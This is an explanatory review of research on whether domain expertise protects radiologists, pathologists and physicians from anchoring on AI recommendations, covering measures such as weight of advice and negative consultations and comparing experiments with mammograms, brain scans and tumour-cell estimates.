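# Does domain expertise protect decision-makers from anchoring on AI recommendations?

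## What is anchoring on an AI recommendation, and how is it measured?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a value or suggestion they have already seen. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers. People who have just seen a high figure tend to give higher estimates than people who have just seen a low one. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many professionals now see a machine's answer before they settle on their own. Software marks suspected tumours for radiologists, proposes drugs to physicians, gives judges a score for the risk of reoffending, and gives auditors an estimate of an asset's value. The professional usually makes the final decision, on the assumption that a trained person will notice when the machine is wrong. Experiments can test whether expertise gives that protection, but the results depend a good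 deal on what the experimenters measure.

### Anchoring before AI

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65, even though the number carried no information about the answer. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

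A simple index measures the strength of anchoring by dividing the gap between the two groups' estimates (20 points) by the gap between the two anchors (55 points), which gives about 36%. An index of 0% would mean that people ignored the anchor, and 100% would mean that their estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

One of the two main explanations for anchoring, proposed by Tversky and Kahneman, is insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it in the right direction, and stop too early. Tversky and Kahneman supported this with a second experiment, in which participants produced the anchor themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both groups fell far short of the correct answer,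 40,320, apparently because they multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed the other explanation, selective recall, in the 1990s. When people consider whether the true figure might be 65, they recall facts that would fit 65, and those facts are still fresh when they make their estimate. The two explanations probably both hold in different settings, but they differ in how much expertise should help. Someone who knows the plausible range should keep adjusting for longer if the problem is stopping too early. Knowledge may help less against selective recall, because an expert also has more facts to draw on, including ones that fit the anchor.

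In the classic 1987 test on professionals, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students visit a house and value it, and gave different groups different asking prices. *Thinking, Fast and Slow in Real Estate Sales*, from Baylor University's Keller Center, reports an anchoring effect of 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, who had no experience of property. For the agents, this meant that a $10,000 difference in the asking price changed what they thought was a reasonable price to pay by about $4,100.

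The researchers then asked what had influenced the valuations. The agents did not mention the asking price. In Kahneman's retelling, reproduced on the web page *yet more kahneman*, they "took pride in their ability to ignore it". The students admitted that it had influenced them.

Seven percentage points is a small advantage for experienced professionals, and a later experiment of the same kind, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, produced an index of 67% for agents. Unlike a random number, an asking price usually reflects some knowledge of the market, so a valuer who gives it some weight may be acting sensibly. The agents' denial that it influenced them is harder to excuse, and it shows that asking professionals whether a recommendation influenced them is a poor way to find out. Experimenters have to compare judgements made with and without the recommendation.

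### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Anchoring can occur with any number from any source. Automation bias is the narrower error of following an automated system's wrong output, or missing something it failed to flag, because one relied on the system instead of checking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the concept to aviation research by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In one of Mosier's simulations, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

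Researchers call it a commission error when a person acts on a wrong cue, and an omission error when a person fails to act because no cue came, as when a pilot on autopilot overlooks a drift in altitude that set off no alert. An omission error can show automation bias without anchoring, because a system that gives no alert offers no value to anchor on. A physician who moves halfway towards a correct recommendation has anchored on it, perhaps to the patient's benefit, but has not shown automation bias. Anchoring and automation bias overlap when a wrong recommendation pulls a person's judgement towards it.

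Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence that contradicts the system, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the system anyway. They apply the word "bias" only when some contradicting evidence is within reach. Expertise alone cannot prevent the weak form, because a radiologist's skill at reading an image doesn't help if the radiologist doesn't look at the image again. It might help with the strong form, where the person has seen the contrary evidence and must decide how much it counts.

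The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when following it would improve the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues link it to people who see a system make errors and then discount its advice, even though it still outperforms human judgement. In an experiment that measures only over-reliance, algorithm aversion will look like good judgement, because a professional who distrusts all software will rarely follow a wrong recommendation.

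It is also unclear how much of the influence of AI advice comes from the fact that an AI gave it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies in which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people numeric predictions about teachers and attributed them either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the studies, and in the third, where they were civil servants, they followed it less. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be the influence that advice has regardless of its source. Conversational systems could change this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

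### Weight of advice

For numerical judgements, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a physician puts a patient's risk of a disease at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean the physician had kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean the physician had adopted the AI's. Equivalently, the final estimate is a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice, here half of 20 plus half of 40.

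The weight measures how far someone moved, but not whether the move made the estimate more accurate. If the true risk is 35%, the physician's move from 20% to 30% reduced the error from 15 points to 5. If the true risk is 20%, the same move turned a correct estimate into one that is 10 points too high. The weight is 0.5 in both cases. The move reduces the error if the true risk is above 25%, the midpoint between the first and final estimates, and increases it if the true risk is below that. A high weight is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. Even the common benchmark of 0.5 is appropriate only when the adviser is about as accurate as the person advised and has reached the estimate independently.

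*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes some weaknesses of the formula before applying these measures to pathologists. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, a small change in the estimate can produce an extreme weight. For example, a first estimate of 39, advice of 40 and a final estimate of 42 give a weight of 3. People can also move away from the advice, which makes the weight negative. Many researchers clip weights to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect.

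An alternative measure divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the physician's first estimate is 20 and the advice is 40, a final estimate of 25 scores 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. A final estimate of 10, which is a move away from the advice, also scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25.

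Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much the unaided judgement and the AI's figure each contribute to the final answer. This avoids the awkward division, but the two contributions are hard to separate when the person and the AI use the same information and tend to agree.

The result also depends on the time between the first estimate and the advice. Some experimenters ask for the first estimate moments before they show the advice. The person then has two anchors, the AI's figure and their own, and Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication experiment suggests that people also anchor strongly on numbers they produce themselves. Others, including Rosbach and colleagues, leave a gap of weeks so that people forget their first answer. But people who repeat a difficult estimate rarely give the same number twice, even without advice, so some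 of the apparent movement towards the AI will be inconsistency. Measuring how much requires a group that makes both estimates unaided.

### Right advice, wrong advice and the need for a baseline

Many professional decisions are yes-or-no judgments rather than numerical estimates, such as whether a tumour is malignant or a drug is suitable. Experimenters can sort these decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person's final answer agreed with it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

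Agreement with the advice doesn't show that the advice had an effect, because the person may already have held the same view. Comparing their final judgement with their unaided one shows what the advice changed.

| Outcome | Unaided judgement was right | Unaided judgement was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | Nothing changes | The advice corrects an error |
| Rejects right advice | The person abandons a correct answer | The error stands, and help goes unused |
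| Follows wrong advice | Negative consultation: the advice leads to a new error | The person would probably have erred anyway |
| Rejects wrong advice | The person keeps a correct answer | The error stands, or the person corrects it without help |

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research on automation bias in 2012, and Goddard's doctoral thesis describes the review in detail. Goddard regards negative consultations, in which people change a right answer to a wrong one after advice, as the clearest measure of automation bias, because counting all wrong answers after wrong advice includes people who were already wrong before they saw it. In the four studies of clinicians with computerised support where negative consultations could be counted, they made up 6% to 11% of cases. Help was more common than harm where the review gives both figures. In a 1999 study by Charles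 Friedman and colleagues, doctors gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In a study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% overall, although 7% of answers went from right to wrong.

Researchers often compare newer results with these figures, which need careful interpretation. The four studies date from 1999 to 2006, and in at least one of them the physicians looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves, which is quite different from receiving a recommendation. The researchers mostly reported the switches in passing. Few of the studies in the wider review stated how often the system was wrong, and a rate calculated over all cases depends heavily on that, because a system that is never wrong cannot produce a negative consultation, however readily its users accept its advice.

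Goddard's own experiment shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Twenty-six British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 fictional patients, saw advice that was correct 70% of the time, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Negative consultations, in which a doctor changed a correct answer to a wrong one, made up 5.2% of all 520 cases, or about 27. Only 156 cases came with wrong advice, so the rate among those was about 17%. The doctors were right at first only about half the time, so if the wrong advice fell evenly across their right and wrong answers, they had roughly 79 correct answers to lose in those 156 cases and lost about 34% of them.

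None of these calculations is possible without an unaided condition. Suppose professionals are right 80% of the time when the AI is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The same 30-point gap could come from right advice helping or wrong advice hurting, depending on how they would have scored alone. If they would have scored 50% on both sets of cases, right advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice did no net harm. If they would have scored 80% on both, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right advice did not improve it.

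Accounting for the errors people would make anyway can greatly reduce the estimated effect of wrong advice. Goddard pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who had received wrong advice with a control group that had not. Clinicians who received wrong advice erred in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the control group. Wrong advice raised the relative risk of an error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%), a much smaller harm than the 54% error rate alone would suggest. Similarly, the automated checklist's effect in the engine-fire simulation should be measured as the difference between 75% and 25%.

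The baseline of unaided performance can come from a separate group or from the same people. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment in which 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would pass too close together, either manually or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. A separate group is enough to estimate the average harm, but counting negative consultations, where someone abandons a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice, requires a record of each person's own unaided judgement.

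### Expertise and protection

"Expert" can refer to someone with years of practice, credentials or measured skill, and a person can have one without the others. Most experiments use years of practice, which are easy to record. Credentials certify that someone once met a standard. Measured skill is how often a person is right without help on the kind of case in question. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* why experience and credentials are imperfect measures of skill. Experience produces skill only when the task is predictable and the person receives prompt, accurate feedback, and researchers who choose experts by reputation or credentials may end up with people who do not perform better. A pathologist who rarely learns how patients fared can practise for 20 years without much correction. If an experiment finds that years of practice made no difference to anchoring,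 expertise may not protect against it, or the participants may have gained little expertise in those years.

AI knowledge, meaning an understanding of how AI systems work and fail, is separate from domain expertise. An excellent radiologist may not know which kinds of image a particular model tends to misread, and an engineer who does know may be unable to read the scan. Using a system regularly is also not the same as understanding it. In one experiment in Goddard's review, familiarity with the system made people worse at monitoring it. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

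Comparing people by measured skill is complicated because skilled people have more correct judgements to lose. Suppose the advice is wrong in 100 cases. An expert who is right 90% of the time unaided starts with 90 correct answers, and a novice who is right 50% of the time starts with 50. If each abandons a fifth of those correct answers to follow the advice, the expert has 18 negative consultations and the novice has 10. The expert looks more gullible, although both yield at the same rate and the expert still finishes with far more correct answers. A fair comparison uses the share of correct first judgements that each group gave up.

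Whether expertise protects against anchoring depends on what protection means. It could mean that experts give advice less weight than novices do, so their judgments shift less. It could also mean that they make fewer errors after wrong advice, or that they are better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who never looks at the recommendation fully meets the first two standards but gains nothing from the system. The third is the most demanding, and it is what most people have in mind when they put an expert in charge of checking a machine.

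Suppose a novice follows 90% of an AI's correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, while a more sceptical colleague follows 50% and 20%. The colleague follows a third as many wrong recommendations, but the gap between the two rates is 30 points for both people. The colleague is harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad. An expert who follows 90% of the correct recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones has a gap of 70 points, which indicates better discrimination.

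The different meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same people. Goddard's review found that inexperienced users were generally more prone to over-reliance, though not in every study. In the prescribing experiment, doctors with less clinical experience changed their decisions more often, so experience protected in the sense of smaller shifts. But the less experienced doctors did not have a higher rate of negative consultations. The experiment could easily have missed a difference, since there were only about 27 negative consultations to analyse.

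## Are experienced radiologists and pathologists less swayed by wrong AI readings?

Since 2023, several teams have shown the same scans, with the same AI errors, to image readers with different levels of experience. In most of these experiments, experienced readers followed wrong advice less often than juniors, though they usually still followed a good deal of it. In the largest study, with 140 radiologists, experience did not predict who gained from AI.

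### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images that guides the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

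Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced readers averaged five months of experience with mammograms, moderately experienced readers 13 months and very experienced readers nearly 11 years.

| Group | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
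| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

After a wrong AI suggestion, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. The two less experienced groups scored almost the same, although one had eight more months of practice.

The experiment did not test readers without AI suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gaps in the table may therefore combine help from right suggestions with harm from wrong ones. When the suggestion was right, readers with five months of practice scored almost as well as readers with 11 years, so either those mammograms were easy or the suggestions helped the less experienced readers a lot.

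The missing baseline also affects the comparison between groups. Suppose both groups would have graded 80% of the 12 mammograms correctly without help. The wrong suggestions would then have made the juniors lose three quarters of their correct answers and the very experienced readers 43%, so experience would have protected them. Now suppose the very experienced readers would have scored 80% alone and the juniors only 35%. Both groups would then have lost about 43% of their correct answers, and experience would have made readers more accurate but no more resistant to bad advice. A low baseline for the juniors is believable, because they rated their own grading skill at a median of two out of ten and the supposed AI at nine.

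Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The accuracy figures follow the same pattern, but an inexperienced reader who tends to grade too high anyway would also get a high score.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan included the unaided reading in a 2026 experiment published in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without help, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with both the category and a heatmap showing the areas that most influenced the AI's output. The AI was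 real, but the researchers secretly moved 30% of its suggestions by one category, making them wrong but not obviously so.

For half of the altered cases, the readers saw the suggestion before they judged the image, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). For the other half, they recorded a judgement before the suggestion appeared, and in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) they changed a correct category to the wrong one. Recording a judgement first seems to have protected them very little.

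However, the two rates measure slightly different things. Some of the AI-first readers would have chosen the wrong category without any advice, so 36.1% probably overstates the AI's influence. The judgement-first rate counts only correct answers that readers abandoned, but divides them by all 180 readings, including any in which the first answer was already wrong. Readers therefore abandoned at least 33.9% of their correct first answers, and probably more.

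The least experienced pair followed the wrong category in 41.7% of AI-first readings and abandoned a correct one in 38.3% of judgement-first readings. The rates for the most experienced pair were 30.0% and 28.3%. Each pair made 60 readings of altered cases in each workflow, so the AI-first rates represent 25 and 18 readings. Even if every reading were independent, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. With two people in each group, the result could also reflect one radiologist's temperament.

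The heatmaps appeared to halve both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The largest drop was among the least experienced readers, whose AI-first rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers were still wrong in about one in six altered cases. The effect was smaller in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. In that model, the odds of following wrong AI-first advice fell by 44%, which would lower a rate of 36% to roughly 24%.

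The study's design may explain part of even that reduction. The heatmap reading came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the suggested category, so a reader could have noticed a mismatch if the heatmap still reflected the AI's original output. A real AI error would not create this mismatch, because the heatmap and the wrong answer come from the same faulty analysis. Readers in the earlier mammogram experiment also had a heatmap they could switch on and off, as the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows, but they still often followed wrong suggestions.

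### False marks on brain scans

The clearest case of experience protecting readers comes from an experiment in which the AI marked a spot instead of proposing a category. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. On every scan, a commercial AI system had marked suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Ten scans had at least one false mark, usually because the system had mistaken a loop in a vessel or a harmless widening at a branch for an aneurysm.

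Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists with four to 14 years in the specialty. Each person read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, an average of about six weeks apart. They had the AI for half of the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second, so that improvement from practice would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. When readers had the AI, they looked at its marks before the original images.

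Without the AI, residents called 63.3% of the falsely marked sites certainly clear, radiologists 60.0% and neuroradiologists 63.3%. With the false marks in view, the residents' figure fell to 23.3%, from 19 of 30 ratings to seven. The radiologists' figure fell to 46.7%, which was not a statistically significant change, and the neuroradiologists' figure stayed at 63.3%. Because the groups' unaided ratings were similar, they cannot explain the difference in how much the ratings changed.

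The residents shifted mostly towards caution. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan at the falsely marked sites rose from nine to 21, while those for catheter angiography, a more invasive test, stayed at one. Their specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom they correctly cleared) fell from 81% to 66%, but the sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance.

The residents also gained the most when the AI was right. Their sensitivity, the share of real aneurysms they found, rose from 69% without the AI to 100% with it, while the neuroradiologists' rose from 94% to 97%. The residents evidently relied heavily on the marks, whether true or false. The neuroradiologists were accurate on both kinds of mark, but they had been accurate before they saw any marks, so the figures don't show whether they weighed the AI's advice well or mostly disregarded it. Their average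 reading time fell from 153.5 to 117.9 seconds, though, which suggests that they used the marks to decide where to look.

The share of clear ratings could also stay the same if some neuroradiologists became more suspicious of a site and equally many became less so. The ratings came from just three people looking at the same ten scans, and Kim and colleagues tested the change in each group separately. A significant change among residents and a non-significant one among specialists does not establish that the two changes differ, though a 40-point fall among residents and none among specialists makes a difference likely.

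A radiologist may also resist the AI's influence on a diagnosis but still order the scan it implies. Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI-marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues attribute such remarks to some of the more experienced readers.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Unlike a false mark, a cancer the AI misses gives the reader no particular spot to inspect. Experienced readers did badly in the one experiment that concentrated on this kind of error. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and falsely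 marked 14 others.

On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without its help to 39% with it. They also moved their gaze less, making 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one place) per second instead of 0.47. They may therefore have searched these images a little less thoroughly, which would make their misses omission errors.

False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the brain-scan experiment. The readers' specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%, so they wrongly recalled fewer healthy women. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. On one normal mammogram, the AI showed three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area without help, but only two did so with the AI. A low score may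 reassure a reader who was already worried about an area and anchor them towards dismissing it.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even without AI. The experiment cannot rule this out because everyone read unaided first and no group read unaided twice. It also had no group of novices, so it cannot show whether experience reduced the effect. The results do suggest that 14 years of practice does not guarantee that a reader will catch what the AI missed.

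### Pathologists and the problem of repeat readings

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. Pathologists need this figure because genetic tests can miss mutations in a sample with too few tumour cells. All the participants first estimated unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. The AI was a working model, so its errors were genuine. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

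The researchers counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. One kind of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted readings, participants moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 readings and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. These 38 negative consultations were about 7% of the AI-assisted readings.

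By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the participants' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 in unhurried readings. Both results are possible because changing an estimate from 70% to 60% can reduce the average error without crossing the threshold, while a small change from 27% to 23% can reverse the answer. Whether the advice helped depends on whether the patient's treatment is decided by the threshold or by the exact figure.

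The regression gave a weight of 0.55 to participants' own first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. The average reliance score, which measures how far participants moved in either direction on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.51. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands (under five years, five to ten, ten to 15 and over 15), or by 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. The 0.06 estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). Only two participants had under five years' experience, while 15 had more than 15 years, so the trend mostly reflects differences among pathologists with at least five years' experience.

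Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.48 for hurried readings and 0.41 for unhurried ones, and the reliance score was 0.54 and 0.48, respectively. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 readings in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points in hurried readings and 19.4 in unhurried ones, but with only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is only suggestive.

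All of these figures compare two readings made two weeks apart, and no control group made both readings unaided, so ordinary inconsistency could account for part of each figure. For example, a pathologist who ignores the AI completely might estimate 30% at first and 40% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate was 50%, the reliance score would be 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5, almost exactly the average in the experiment.

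The regression has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. A pathologist's first estimate imperfectly predicts their second. If the AI is reasonably accurate, its estimate also helps predict the pathologist's second estimate, because both are responses to the same image. A regression will therefore give weight to the AI's estimate as well as the pathologist's first, even if the pathologist never saw the AI's number.

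Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that the pathologist's underlying opinions vary across images with a standard deviation of 25 points. The pathologist's repeat estimates scatter around those opinions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI's estimates scatter around them, independently, with a standard deviation of 11. When the AI has no influence at all, the expected weight on each guide is its precision (one divided by its variance) as a share of the total precision:

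weight on first estimate = (1/10²) / (1/10² + 1/11² + 1/25²) ≈ 0.50

weight on AI estimate = (1/11²) / (1/10² + 1/11² + 1/25²) ≈ 0.42

These are close to the weights Rosbach and colleagues found. If the AI's scatter were twice as large, its weight would drop to about 0.15. The share of the 0.44 that reflects anchoring therefore depends on how consistent the pathologists are and how closely the AI tracks their opinions. The fall in average error suggests the AI had some real influence, since people who repeat a task without feedback usually have little reason to improve.

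The same problem affects the findings on experience and time pressure. If senior pathologists give steadier estimates than their juniors, they will have lower reliance scores even if the AI influences both groups equally. Likewise, a countdown that makes people's estimates more erratic will raise their scores even if they pay the AI no more attention. The experiment does not isolate anchoring, although both findings fit what most researchers would expect of it.

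### Experience and the benefit from AI

The largest study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), examined which radiologists benefit from AI and showed how badly this kind of inconsistency can mislead. It analysed 140 radiologists in a chest X-ray experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, with and without seeing an AI's probabilities. Yu and colleagues defined the benefit of AI as the reduction in a radiologist's average error on that scale.

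After a correction for measurement error, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. Neither experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools before predicted which half a radiologist would be in. When Yu and colleagues combined these three characteristics to predict each radiologist's benefit, the group predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and the group predicted to benefit less gained 0.09.

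Radiologists' skill, measured by their error without AI, did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. A simpler analysis that used the same cases to measure both unaided skill and improvement would have made weaker radiologists appear to gain more. Radiologists who do badly on a set of cases tend to do better on the same cases next time, with or without AI, because some of their errors were bad luck.

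Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they used a single set for comparison, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.36 points of extra benefit, a highly significant result. With separate sets, the relationship was no longer significant. A study that finds the greatest gains among weak readers deserves little confidence unless it takes a similar precaution.

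Experience may have failed to predict the benefit of AI because that benefit combines help from right advice with harm from wrong advice. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a junior who follows it readily might correct ten errors and make seven new ones, while a senior who follows it sparingly might correct four and make one. Both would gain three correct answers, so experience would not predict the benefit, even though the junior made seven times as many new errors. Similarly, the residents in the brain-scan experiment gained a lot from true marks but also shifted a lot towards false ones.

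The X-ray study does not refute the claim that experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong advice, because its analysis of experience pooled all of the AI's predictions, most of which were close to the truth. But it is evidence against the related assumption that a hospital can use seniority to decide who should have the AI.

Wrong predictions misled the radiologists as a whole. When the AI was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced their error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points, but only 371 of well over 100,000 readings fell in this group. Moderate underestimates by the AI tended to improve the radiologists' accuracy, while overestimates of the same size reduced it. An AI error can help a radiologist who would otherwise err in the opposite direction. For example, if the truth is 30, a radiologist who would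 have said 40 may see an AI estimate of 10 and settle on 25, which halves the error. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from this pattern, because the radiologist's estimate, the AI's estimate and the truth are all related.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for the disagreements is that the studies included so few very experienced readers. The two mammogram experiments had five and two, and the brain-scan experiment that sorted radiologists by seniority had three. In groups that small, one unusually sceptical or trusting person can change the result. All three experiments lean the same way, which is some evidence of an advantage, as is the trend among pathologists, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

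Chance is a less convincing explanation for the contrast between the neuroradiologists, who showed no net shift, and the screening readers, whose sensitivity fell by 32 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that people can easily check a marked region by looking at it, whereas checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This might explain the contrast, and it fits the experiments with experienced image readers reasonably well.

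| Experiment | What the wrong advice looked like | Most experienced readers | Effect on those readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A mark on a healthy artery | 3 | No net change in ratings |
| Pesapane and colleagues | A category one step too high or too low | 2 | Followed about 30% of AI-first errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A wrong category | 5 | 45.5% correct, against 82.3% after right advice |
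| Taib and colleagues | No mark on a cancer | 10 | Sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% |

Checking whether an AI has mistaken a loop in an artery for an aneurysm requires domain expertise. A neuroradiologist who looks at the marked artery can often tell the difference, but a first-year resident may not be able to. A BI-RADS category is harder to refute, because neighbouring categories shade into each other and two good radiologists may disagree about the same image. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, a reader can catch the miss only by searching the entire image, which is the work the AI was supposed to reduce.

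The experiments differ in many other ways, though, and the neuroradiologists' performance has a simpler explanation. They were working in their own specialty and found 94% of the aneurysms without help, so they had little need of advice. The screening readers were given cases that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, and without help they correctly cleared only 21% of the falsely marked ones. Perhaps experts resist wrong advice only when they are sure of the answer, whatever form the advice takes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same readers the same images, with the AI's error shown as a mark in some cases and as a category in others.

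The artificial error rates make all of these results harder to interpret. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in both experiments with altered or invented categories, and in nearly half of the screening cases. Readers who see that many errors may become suspicious. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 student and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Their trust in it fell during the study, although each participant saw just three examinations. People would have less reason to doubt an AI that is almost always right, so they might follow its rare errors more often than the readers in these experiments did.

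A false mark is less artificial than a wrong category in this respect. Kim and colleagues assume that about 2% of people have an aneurysm. In 1,000 scans, an AI that catches 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy people would flag about 18 people with an aneurysm and 162 without. Roughly nine in ten flags would be false, compared with half in the experiment. Radiologists using such a system would get constant practice at dismissing false marks, but little at noticing the one or two aneurysms per 1,000 scans that it misses.

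The total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow its errors. The most experienced pair in the Milan experiment followed about 30% of the wrong AI-first categories. If they followed errors at the same rate with an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases, wrong advice would affect 1.5% of their readings, compared with 9% for an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases. Nobody knows whether the rate would stay the same. Part of the seniors' advantage may come from noticing early that the system makes mistakes, which would be harder with a system that seldom makes them.

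## Are experienced physicians less swayed when they diagnose and choose treatment?

Experienced physicians tend to trust AI less than their juniors do, but studies disagree about whether this makes their decisions better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who worked with AI, 34 of which examined expertise. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, including most of the experiments on radiologists and pathologists described above, so it is largely separate evidence.

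| What the studies measured | Lower for experts | No clear difference | Higher for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful it seemed | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Improvement in performance with AI | 6 | 9 | 2 |

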